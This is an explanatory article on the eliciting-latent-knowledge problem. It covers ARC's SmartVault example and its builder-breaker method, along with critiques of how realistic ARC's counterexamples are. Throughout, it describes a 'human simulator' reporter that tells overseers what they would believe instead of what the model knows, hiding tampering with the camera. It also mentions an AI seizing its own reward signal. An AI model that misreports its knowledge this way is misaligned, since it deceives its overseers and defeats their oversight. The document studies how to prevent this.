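# Disputes over the realism of counterexamples in eliciting latent knowledge

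## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the builder-breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making future machine learning systems act as people intend, published the report in December 2021. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

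ARC's report proposes a series of training strategies and rejects each by describing a hypothetical AI on which the strategy would fail. It contains no experiments. Critics objected that no real training run would produce AIs like these. Judging that objection requires knowing why ARC used hypothetical AIs and what rules it followed in inventing them.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

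The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model trained to take the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predict the video the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches through possible action sequences (for simplicity, one can imagine it trying all of them), and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

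Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, which helps the vault beat sophisticated thieves but also causes the problem. The search scores a plan by how its predicted video looks, so a plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that lets it be stolen while the camera shows a picture of it can both score well. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for lay readers, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The owner sees a diamond and approves, and training then pushes the AI towards helping thieves who use photographs.

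One could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough planner might defeat the extra cameras too, and because they don't want an endless contest between people adding sensors and machines searching for ways around them. They start instead from the observation that the predictor must already have the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robbery, something inside it must reflect what the robber did to the camera. This information is the latent knowledge, and they aim to get it by asking the predictor.

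The *reporter* is the component that answers questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor's network so that it can use everything the predictor has computed. The obvious way to train it is on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, and they label each case with an answer they are sure of. Researchers hope that a reporter trained this way will still answer truthfully when the plans become too clever for anyone to check.

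### Two reporters with the same score

To say what such a reporter might learn instead, one needs some picture of the predictor's insides. Christiano and colleagues mostly use a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with probabilities linking them. Each variable is a node, an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the probabilities of each node given the nodes that point to it:

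P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then infers everything else, including the second part of the video. The report models the human in the same way, but with a different net, and lets the human see both parts of the video. The report says that a real network would be messier than this.

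The two nets may not share their basic concepts. A person may have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is at that point. ARC calls this an *ontology mismatch*. Translation is easy in this example, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which human description fits. ARC wants the *direct translator*, a reporter that answers questions by translating the predictor's model of the world into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions in general, or even to say why one should expect them to exist.

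The *human simulator* is the reporter ARC fears. It takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and outputs what a person would believe after watching.

Suppose the search finds a plan in which a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond. The predictor's net assigns high probability to a screen in front of the lens and a diamond in the robber's pack, so it forecasts a video of a diamond on its pedestal. Someone asks whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator looks up the diamond's location, converts it into the human's terms and answers no. The human simulator answers as a person watching the forecast video would. That person would see a diamond and would not understand the long list of actuator commands, so the simulator answers yes. Acting on this answer, the owner approves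 the plan, and the search again favours tampering that would fool a person.

In a variant that Christiano and colleagues describe, the screen later rips in view of the camera. Now a person watching to the end would realise what had happened, and the human simulator answers correctly. Laid side by side, the reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in only one case out of four:

| What happens under the plan | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
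|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber hides the theft behind a screen, which later rips | Diamond, then a torn screen | No | No |
| The robber hides the theft behind a screen, which holds | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

People can label the upper three rows reliably, and both reporters score perfectly on them. The owner needs help with the bottom row, which nobody can label correctly by watching. If a labeller let such a case into the training data with the mistaken answer "yes", the human simulator would score better than the other reporter. The report mostly sets labelling errors aside and treats the error-free case as hard enough. The two reporters score equally in that case, so their scores don't determine whether training would produce the human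 simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem formally. A variable is *latent* for a party that does not observe it directly. The developers want honest answers about variables that are latent for them, but their feedback cannot depend directly on those variables. An answer about a variable counts as honest if the AI's own model, given what the AI observes, gives no other value a higher probability. An honest answer can therefore be false if the AI is mistaken.

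Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, trained on an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The AI could fit these labels equally well by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. They call the second, unwanted policy an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person. Their version assumes that the AI and the developers share one set of variables, which removes ontology mismatch. That is a large omission if the aim is to settle the dispute over the counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest held in early 2022, describes all of them as depending on such a mismatch.

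### What could tip the balance

A training method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Everyone in this debate relies on some inductive bias. For example, a reporter that answered correctly except in 2022, when it said "banana", would fit any data collected in 2021, but Christiano and colleagues don't use such examples because they think realistic training would avoid them.

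A builder who doesn't trust the existing bias can add to it with a *regularizer*, a penalty in the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) that favours one kind of reporter:

total loss = error on the training questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Since both reporters make no errors on the training questions, the one with the smaller penalty scores better. The penalty might measure how complicated the reporter is, or how much computation it uses. Either might favor the direct translator, because a human simulator has to contain a working model of a person's reasoning, while a direct translator might need only something closer to a dictionary.

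A solution also has to be *competitive*, meaning that it takes only a little more computation than training the unaligned model, which a developer would build with no attempt at honesty. The finished system should also run about as fast and do its original job about as well. ARC's reason is that if the honest vault costs far more than the ordinary one, somebody will build the ordinary one. Because of this requirement, a builder cannot propose that people, helped by AI assistants, study the predictor's world for as long as it takes to understand everything in it.

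### The rules of the game

ARC runs its research as a game on paper. A *builder* proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker* looks for ways they could fail. One person can play both parts. Christiano's earlier post *My research methodology* describes essentially the same method, which alternates between thinking up an algorithm and thinking up a plausible story about how it fails.

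1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a *test case*: a hypothetical predictor, human and body of data on which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The test case and the bad reporter together make up a *counterexample*.
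5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

If the builder wins the argument at step five, play returns to step two and the breaker must find a new case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy. The SmartVault story contains one complete round. The builder proposed training on easy questions, and the breaker supplied a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets. The builder hoped training would produce the direct translator, and the breaker pointed out that it could produce the human simulator instead. ARC judged that the breaker won the round. Both players may leave details vague, as a mathematician does in an informal proof, as long as they could fill them in if asked.

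The breaker also has a burden of proof, and must argue that the model understands the question, that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong rather than just odd or debatable, and that the model knows better, for example because it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on judgement, because it considers its existing counterexamples too clear-cut for the definition to matter.

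ARC calls the problem restricted to these clear cases the *narrow* version of ELK, the only version the report takes on. A narrow question is one that a person already understands and whose answer would be plain to anyone who knew what was going on. The breaker can use a case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one in which someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The events leading up to the answer may still be beyond human understanding. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the report, Cotra explained that a theft by incomprehensible technology still counts because people can understand that the diamond is gone.

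In the same thread, Ramana Kumar questioned Xu's claim that a state of the world either really contains a diamond or doesn't, even where a person might be unable to tell from any set of observations. Kumar doubted that ambiguity about the world could be separated from ambiguity about what a person can observe. In reply, ARC's side granted that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but held that one can build toy worlds in which the facts that normally give rise to beliefs about diamonds are plainly absent, although nothing a person could do there would reveal their absence. That seems good enough for rejecting a strategy that fails in such a world, but a weaker basis for declaring a strategy successful. ARC's side itself expressed more confidence in using these notions to judge counterexamples than in turning them into a definition.

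Christiano and colleagues think narrow questions may be all that safety requires, because if AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can wait until then to answer the harder questions about what they want.

### Step five

Disputes over realism arise at step five of the game. A critic who says that no trained network would reason like ARC's hypothetical predictor is making the builder's last available move, whether or not the critic thinks of it as a game.

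The builder can challenge a counterexample in two main ways. They can ask for more and more detail until the scenario contradicts itself, or argue that the strategy would produce the desired reporter even in the breaker's test case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives an example of the first using one of his own stories. He had imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. The objection was correct, but the original difficulty came back when he replaced the story with one about an AI that models some things roughly and at a high level but still uses concepts that are lower-level than ours, or merely alien to us.

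The builder has the heavier burden at this step, because the breaker needs only a consistent story and the builder has to find the flaw in it. Christiano and colleagues consider a builder who claims that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent (the standard procedure for training neural networks) can learn. They accept this as a valid move, but they don't see how the builder would expose an inconsistency if the breaker simply answers "no" each time the builder asks whether people could have discovered a particular fact. The 2022 contest kept the same arrangement, allowing entrants to argue that features of ARC's test cases were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

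The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also holds strategies to a *worst-case standard*, rejecting any that fails in some plausible case, however unlikely, so "implausible" at step five has to mean more than "improbable". ARC acknowledges on its home page that by ruling out algorithms on paper it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". But working on paper is faster, because ARC can consider a great many ideas without building any of them.

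## How unlikely a counterexample was allowed to be

Whether a builder wins at step five depends on what "implausible" means. Someone who calls one of ARC's counterexamples implausible or unrealistic may be making any of four complaints, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

| Standard | The builder's complaint | A story that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically consistent | The details contradict each other | A reporter works only from the video, yet infallibly detects thefts that leave the video unchanged |
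| Physically possible | No machine could do this | A predictor simulates every atom around it, including those of its own computer |
| Plausible | This clashes with what people know about minds or training | An ordinarily trained reporter starts answering "banana" when the year turns 2022 |
| Likely | This could happen but probably won't | A predictor does nothing except inference in one huge Bayes net |

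ARC's counterexamples had to be logically consistent and physically possible, but they didn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor working by inference in a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a strategy isn't allowed to fail on it, "regardless of how likely that is". In a footnote comparing their method with an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the risks of AI, they say they are more open to "weird" counterexamples, meaning ones that "seem plausible but unlikely". One such case, a favourite of theirs, is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. They don't expect it to come true, but they find it a fruitful source of simple examples.

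Christiano and colleagues use "plausibility" for two different judgements. For the test case, meaning the predictor, the human and the data, they require only a consistent and possible story, but for the bad reporter they also consider whether training could really produce it. They leave out the reporter that says "banana" in 2022, which is as consistent and physically possible as the human simulator, because they expect realistic regularization to get rid of it. Likelihood therefore counts for something when they choose bad reporters. They place no similar limit on predictors, although training produces those too, and a critic can fairly ask why the tendencies of training should matter for reporters and not for predictors.

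The rule even allows premises that everyone in the discussion believes are false. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra agreed with a questioner that people don't reason using Bayes nets. But she wrote that a world where the beings whose values one wanted to protect did reason that way wouldn't be inconsistent or impossible, and one wouldn't want alignment to fail there. Since ARC considers the worst case, a builder can't dismiss a counterexample just by calling it unrealistic.

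Christiano's reply in the same thread narrows this a little by saying that ARC did want to hear about ways in which the assumption was "importantly unrealistic". A footnote in the report suggests what would qualify. A builder may name an important property of human learning that the Bayes net leaves out and demand a test case that includes it. For example, if a strategy relies on people's ability to run experiments, its builder can insist on a human who runs experiments. The objection that brains aren't Bayes nets is not enough by itself, because it gives no reason to think the strategy would do better with brains.

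Christiano and colleagues allow that realism could affect when a strategy fails. They imagine a method that works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. With a messy real AI, the same method might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those wouldn't belong to any single model of the world. In this example, the extra mess only delays the failure. A separate and major objection is that real networks may not work anything like this.

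### What the predictor has to know

However strange the story, the breaker still has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better.

To establish understanding, it is enough that the model can predict what people would say in almost any hypothetical case that would clarify the terms. The demand for an unambiguous error is stricter. ARC's rules therefore exclude some very realistic cases, even though they allow some unlikely ones. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, the bad air that doctors once believed caused disease. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a question about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' idea of miasma is not detailed enough to settle what the true answer would be.

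Knowledge gets the longest treatment, and an appendix lists signs that a model knows something. To illustrate them with the robber's fake screen, suppose the reporter is asked whether a screen stands in front of the camera and answers no.

- The question concerns a definite thing in the world, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers to it.
- The screen has visible effects, and people roughly understand them.
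- The AI understands how people talk about screens and cameras, and it would answer correctly in cases where people could work out the truth.
- The screen matters to the predictor's training loss. With the diamond gone and no screen, the best forecast would show an empty pedestal.
- Something in the predictor's computation varies reliably with the presence of a screen, and this makes its forecasts better.
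- Thanks to that same feature, the forecast of a diamond scores well on this occasion, and it would have scored badly if there had been no screen.

The report treats a case that meets all its conditions as compelling but not conclusive evidence against a strategy, because a model could conceivably meet them and still, intuitively, not know. The builder should then argue that the model doesn't know, and human judgement decides. In a later forum discussion, one of the report's authors said more briefly that a model knows the value of something when it behaves differently depending on that value in order to get a lower loss. The same author admitted that this isn't well defined, and called it the main way in which ELK itself isn't well defined.

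The looseness is a small problem for a breaker, who can choose the clearest case available. It's a bigger problem for anyone who wants to prove that ELK is impossible. The author remarked that such proofs very often rely on cases where nobody can say whether the model knows.

Derek Shiller, in *Two Challenges for ELK*, doubts that one can easily distinguish what a predictor believes from what it merely represents. A careful AI guarding a vault might model what the thief believes, what a guard believes, and what a superintelligent observer with access to the same sensors would conclude. The observer would nearly always agree with the AI during training, so a reporter could do well on every training question by learning to report the observer's opinion. The AI's view might also emerge from several specialised parts. Shiller compares a reporter that relies on one part to somebody who finds out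 what the US Senate thinks by asking Joe Manchin, then a pivotal senator, which works only until the balance of votes changes.

Shiller's other challenge concerns beliefs that have no representation of their own. A reporter would have to infer these, much as a film's audience infers how much time has passed between two scenes. It might infer too freely and attribute beliefs to the model that the model doesn't hold. *ELK Thought Dump* likewise treats semantics, the question of how anything gets its meaning, as central to ELK.

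ARC's list doesn't fully answer Shiller, because the predictor's representation of what the thief believes also varies with facts about the world and also improves the forecast, since thieves act on their beliefs. But none of this makes a strategy that ARC had rejected work. Shiller presents the two challenges as problems that would remain even after someone had found a way to avoid the human simulator, so they give the breaker more bad reporters to propose. In the screen example, there is also little doubt about which representation matters, since the forecast of a diamond comes true only if the screen is there.

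### The predictor that had to simulate itself

Christiano's earlier post on his methodology contains a story that failed the test. He told it against one of his own proposals, *imitative generalization*. In this method, a computer searches through models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. It looks for a model that the person finds plausible and that lets the person predict the data well. Christiano left the details open, but a natural way to score a model is

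score = log P(model) + log P(data | model)

where P(model) is how probable the person finds the model before seeing the data. Researchers hope that the winning model will both predict the video and tell the person whether somebody has hacked the camera.

In Christiano's story, the best model is a simulation of physics at the level of atoms. Call it L, and let it include a recipe for reading the video file off the simulated computer that stores it. Let T be the additional facts that a person would want, such as which arrangements of atoms are diamonds and which are robbers. L already predicts the video perfectly well, so adding T doesn't improve the predictions:

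P(data | L and T) = P(data | L)

But adding a claim to a list can't make the list more probable, so P(L and T) is at most P(L), and normally lower. Leaving T out therefore normally gives a better score. The person then gets an excellent forecast of the video but can't find the robber in it.

The story was physically impossible because the simulation would have to contain the computer running it, so it was not yet a valid counterexample to imitative generalization. In Christiano's repaired version, the AI uses rougher concepts that are still alien to people, and the person has the same trouble finding the robber.

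The rules of the game allow the breaker to make this repair, because the argument didn't depend on the impossible premise of modeling every atom. It required only a model that predicts the video without using the concepts people care about, and a way to extract the video with little computation. Christiano judged that the failure is "probably something that could actually happen".

But the new story is weaker evidence, because nobody can write out a model that is merely alien and check it for contradictions. People know roughly what a simulation of atoms would contain, so they can see that it has no entry for "robber", and Christiano could find the flaw. The flaw may also have been informative. A predictor that can't track every atom has to summarise, and a builder could argue that any good summary of the vault would include something like a diamond and something like a robber. The repaired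 story just assumes that it wouldn't. In their later report, Christiano and colleagues specified one test case in unusual detail, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, so breakers can evidently be precise, at least about a world much simpler than the real one.

Christiano's post also suggests that when a story contradicts a solid fact, the players should state that fact as an assumption, explain exactly why it excuses the failure, and throw out every story that violates it. A critic who calls a story unrealistic can therefore win step five by naming the fact about training that the story violates and showing how a strategy could rely on that fact.

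### A breaker who only says no

The burden of proof is most lopsided in ARC's reply to a strategy that uses AI assistants to speed up science. The builder hopes these assistants could help people learn whatever the predictor knows and then correctly label even sophisticated tampering.

In this counterexample, gradient descent may learn some things with less computation than science would need. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers to improve its forecasts, while people learn by weighing arguments and doing experiments. The steps of one process don't correspond to steps of the other, so reaching the same knowledge might take far more computation by one route. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" draws this intuition from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why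 a particular protein folds as it does. The vault's AI could then tamper with the camera by exploiting something that people, using a similar amount of computation, never come to understand.

To defeat this, the builder has to defend a claim about everything gradient descent could ever learn:

*Whatever gradient descent can learn with a given amount of computation, people and their assistants can learn with only a little more.*

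The breaker needs only one counterexample to reject each proposal, whether the builder suggests taking the camera apart or running a million experiments. The requirement that solutions be competitive makes the breaker's job even easier, since the breaker can also reject a proposal for needing too many resources.

Theoretical computer science has a similar imbalance. The designer of an algorithm must show that it runs fast on every input, while a critic needs only one slow input. But that critic produces the input, and anyone can run the algorithm on it. Christiano concedes in his methodology post that one can specify a graph completely but never a story about the world, so theorists in computer science have a better basis for judging what counts as a hard case. He thinks the difference is mostly one of degree, because these theorists also start from vague hard cases and rarely need to write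 out the whole graph. He adds that early cryptographers worked with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and that exact definitions of security came later.

A string of denials fits poorly with another of ARC's rules, that a player should always be able to make a vague claim more precise. If the breaker can't say what the unlearnable fact is or how gradient descent found it, their story is consistent but imprecise. The science strategy still seems to have no guarantee of working, and the AlphaFold comparison makes that worry reasonable, but the counterexample doesn't show how often the strategy would fail.

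### Proposals ranked by their chances

Orpheus16, who had entered ARC's contest and later reviewed *ARC's first technical report* on the forum LessWrong, found it strange that a single counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. To Orpheus16, it seemed more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. The reviewer would have liked ARC to discuss cases of medium difficulty and to give estimates, for example that a technique raises the chance of getting the direct translator by about 2%. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and came to believe that human-level AI was two years away.

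Another commenter, who had read a draft of the report, asked which of the proposed penalties were likely to help, especially in worlds where the others had failed. One of the authors replied that ARC's methodology wasn't well suited to answering most such questions, and that once one gives up on the worst case, the reasoning has to become much messier and draw more on experiments. This is a substantial concession, because a proposal that lost the game may still be the best one available, and no one can use the game to find out.

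ARC accepts this limitation mainly because it fears running out of time. A strategy that depends on people outsmarting the AI could work well up to about human level and then fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning, because weaker systems wouldn't show the problem. If progress is fast, nobody will have time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues therefore want strategies that keep working however large the models become and whatever training puts into them.

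ARC also thinks that the stricter standard could make research easier. It lets researchers work with simple examples, and if anyone can win the game at all, aiming for the harder target greatly narrows the search. The report gives Christiano's estimate of the chance that worst-case ELK has a solution as perhaps 50%. In his methodology post, he had also given about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. This was one of his reasons for wanting theoretical and empirical work to happen at the same time. ARC does not claim that aligning powerful AI requires its method.

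Cryptographers have another reason to assume the worst. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so a rare weakness is as dangerous as a common one. They therefore design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although most messages go unread. The SmartVault's search for plans is similar. It compares a vast number of plans and picks the one with the best-looking result, so if even a few plans would look excellent and fool the reporter, the search will tend to find them. Gradient descent, which trains the predictor, doesn't search for predictors that would defeat ARC's strategy. If one way of thinking in a thousand would defeat it, and training favours that one no more than the rest, the strategy works 999 times in a thousand. Worst-case reasoning is therefore better justified for plans than for how the predictor thinks, which is what many of the disputed counterexamples concern. ARC's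 best defence is that nobody knows what proportion of ways of thinking would defeat its strategy.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, tried to bring probability into the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He treats the builder and breaker as partners who want a plan that rests on few assumptions, each stated openly and as plausible as possible. In his version, the builder may argue for a conclusion that is only probable. If a counterexample seems too improbable to matter, the builder has to add an explicit assumption that rules it out, and the breaker can attack that assumption.

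In the comments, Demski illustrated this with coins. The builder says that at least one coin will come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. With ten fair coins the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the stakes are large enough, but with billions of coins it is negligible. Demski added that an improbable counterexample may be one of many, and a hundred separate ones with a chance of one in a thousand each could add up to one in ten.

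The coin example makes the rule clear, but the odds of a coin flip are known. No one has comparable figures for the chance that a future predictor will use alien concepts, so players of the probabilistic game would spend much of their time arguing about the odds, which ARC's version avoids by ignoring probabilities.

Demski also warns against reading counterexamples as forecasts. When a breaker describes an AI trained by reward that seizes control of its own reward signal, the breaker claims only that the rewards can't rule such an AI out, since it would score just as well in training. Readers of alignment research might mistake this for a confident prediction. Demski places the human simulator in the same class. The objection that training probably wouldn't produce a human simulator may be correct, but it doesn't contradict the breaker.

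Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments under Demski's post that this style of argument leads people astray. Each time they accept a speculative danger, they restrict themselves to strategies that would survive it, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network that first learns by predicting and imitating data and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond but not other objects. He conjectured that such a network wouldn't start with a detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, a desire to please the training process might never develop.

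Turner granted that he might be wrong, but complained that breakers go straight from "this could fail" to "this won't work" instead of asking which training settings cause the failure. He argued that if the uncertainty is large and research could reduce it, one should do the research before abandoning the approach. He suggested taking a network trained by imitation, locating the concepts that drive its decisions, and watching how further training with rewards connects them to its behaviour.

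Demski answered that a builder is free to make this argument, and that if the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder's next move is to test it. Turner accepted that he was objecting to the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version, and agreed that his point had mostly been the value of experiments. His criticism does seem to apply to ARC's original rules, under which a builder who loses a round looks for another strategy and couldn't return to the old one even if an experiment showed that the breaker's case is very rare.

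Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much an experiment could show. Demski admitted to a bias against evidence from present-day systems, because he didn't see how to extrapolate confidently from them to far more capable ones. He found Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller networks, but suspected that a large enough network would by chance contain the beginnings of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour before training began. Training would then have to favour the right one. Turner replied that one could make this argument against any training objective, even a perfect one, and that Demski was singling out one bad possibility from the enormous range of things a network might learn first.

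## Whether training would produce a human simulator

Nearly all of ARC's counterexamples end with the human simulator or a more capable relative of it. A builder who could show that training won't produce such a reporter would therefore reopen much of the game. The case for worrying about it starts from who writes the labels:

1. People label the training data.
2. Where their labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the data equally well.
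3. Where people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes.
4. The labels therefore never favour the direct translator, and only inductive bias can.

Astral Codex Ten says that an AI trained on error-free labels would choose between a direct translator and a human simulator "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". The coin flip is misleading as an estimate of the odds, since a training method with a strong bias might produce the same reporter every time. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

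### Why translation might come naturally

A builder can answer that the bias in training probably favours honesty. The predictor has already computed where the diamond went, and a direct translator only has to report the result. A human simulator has to start again with less information, inferring from the finished video what a person would conclude.

ARC accepts that this argument has some merit. Christiano and colleagues call honest generalisation "prima facie plausible", and say that the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate the predictor's understanding into human language. But their worst-case standard requires more than plausibility.

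How natural it is to translate the predictor's knowledge depends on how the predictor stores it. If a single neuron represents the answer, ARC expects either training or a manual search through the neurons to find it fairly easily, although someone might still pick a neuron that tracks whether a person *thinks* there is a diamond. If the answer is spread over a huge number of unfamiliar quantities, extracting it could be more complicated than simulating a person, and the builder's argument would then favour the simulator.

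ARC also wanted someone to test whether the simple strategy really fails. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, a reader suggested using AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. One of the report's authors agreed that researchers could train a system to play Go and to answer questions about board positions, using human answers, and then see whether it answers correctly where people can't judge. The author said it would be great to find out. In 2021 the builder and the breaker were both guessing about the result, though researchers later ran such tests on language models.

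### An operator who sets traps

The claim that correct labels fit both reporters equally well assumes that the labeller knows only what an observer could work out. A builder can change that by having a trusted person operate the vault's actuators, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and makes a plan that exploits number 9. An observer who knows just as much thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that the plan exploits none of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. (If the observer's three ideas were random, there would be a 3% chance that they included number 9.) The operator labels the case as tampering. The human simulator gives the observer's answer and is marked wrong, while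 the direct translator is marked right as long as the predictor noticed the attack.

Operators can have a very large advantage. Someone who writes and encrypts a message knows what it says, but an equally clever reader might need an exponentially long time to find out.

The breaker replies with a better simulator. This reporter still looks only at the actions and the two parts of the video, but it does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, like an observer patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities. An earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, defines an idealised person who answers in this way:

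HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. The idealised person considers every course of events that fits the observations, works out how probable each one is, and answers from those probabilities. Real people make errors and run out of time, so this reporter no longer simulates any particular person.

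The operator's traps don't catch the human simulator. If the predictor correctly forecasts an innocent-looking video because it has spotted vulnerability 9, a reporter that reasons well with human concepts should spot it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. The two reporters give different answers only later, when a stronger AI uses something no person knows. In ARC's example, a fact about transistors lets the AI corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

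| Tampering | Direct translator | Simulator of an observer | Best inference in the human's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy and visible | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| An operator's trap, which the predictor spots | Reports it | Misses it | Reports it |
| A transistor effect unknown to people | Reports it | Misses it | Misses it |

### What the better simulator assumes

This reply depends on three assumptions, and the original human simulator needed none of them.

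- The observer could have followed the operator's plan if someone had explained it. ARC gives everybody the same Bayes net for simplicity, and says that if people know different things, each can label the cases they understand.
- The reporter finds the operator's idea whenever the predictor does. ARC admits that perfect inference in the human's net would take too much computation, so it settles for best effort. But the predictor searches one net and the reporter another, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other. ARC acknowledges "important subtleties" here, which matter most for penalties on computation time.
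- The predictor knows something that is missing from the human's net. If people's concepts and beliefs covered everything the predictor uses, then the best inference from the same evidence would simply be the honest answer.

The last assumption makes the better simulator a much milder threat. It would catch every trick that a tireless expert could catch from the video and the action sequence, including many that would fool the vault's real owner. The builder still loses the round under the worst-case standard, but someone ranking proposals by how much they help would probably rate the operator's traps highly.

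There is also some doubt about what this reporter would say in the transistor case. Its training labels came from operators who knew what they were doing, so to predict a label here it has to imagine an operator who produced this action sequence. Christiano and colleagues suppose that it would imagine an operator who stumbled on the sequence and is as surprised as everyone else. They concede that this isn't the most likely explanation, but defend it as a plausible way for a model to generalise, because training never included anything so improbable. They add that the most likely explanation might be worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions. The label could be false in either case.

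### Mistakes in the labels

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written years before ARC's report, describes what happens when training labels are incorrect. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another, User2, presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on it. The designers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, but the label depends on a chain of causes that includes User2's eyes, judgement and finger.

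Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries explains this label, but a model that includes the peel on the floor can. The same is true when a plastic strawberry fools User2. Concepts late in the causal chain from strawberry to button press implicitly include everything earlier, because strawberries do cause people to press the button, but earlier concepts can't account for later accidents. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI with enough understanding will always fit the labels best by learning "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed". The problem might appear late, if the AI understands strawberries during development but User2's psychology only afterwards.

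Yudkowsky expects that if a designer forbade the strawberry concept from referring to User2, training would still push the concept toward a set of very complicated properties of the object that together amount to a model of User2's reactions. He still thinks machine learning may be able to solve the problem, perhaps by capping the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, or by regularization that keeps all inference about User2 in one place.

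ARC agrees about the mechanism but disagrees about its importance. In a comment on *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano says that the honest policy must do exactly as well on the labels as the policy that predicts people's answers, or training will favor the latter. This is harder than avoiding false labels. A commenter under *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that most questions have many correct answers that differ in wording. If training rewards a reporter for matching the words a person would choose, it rewards modeling that person well, even when every label is true.

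Christiano's remedy is to stop rewarding imitation. For each answer A, the training process generates an alternative A′, and a person compares them:

loss(A) = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

If the reporter is penalized only for unambiguously bad answers, it isn't penalized for differences in wording or on questions where the person is unsure. But few forecasts are unambiguously bad. If the diamond stayed in the room and the reporter had given this a 10% chance, a person can't be certain that 90% would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues think that drawing many samples from the predictor can get around this problem.

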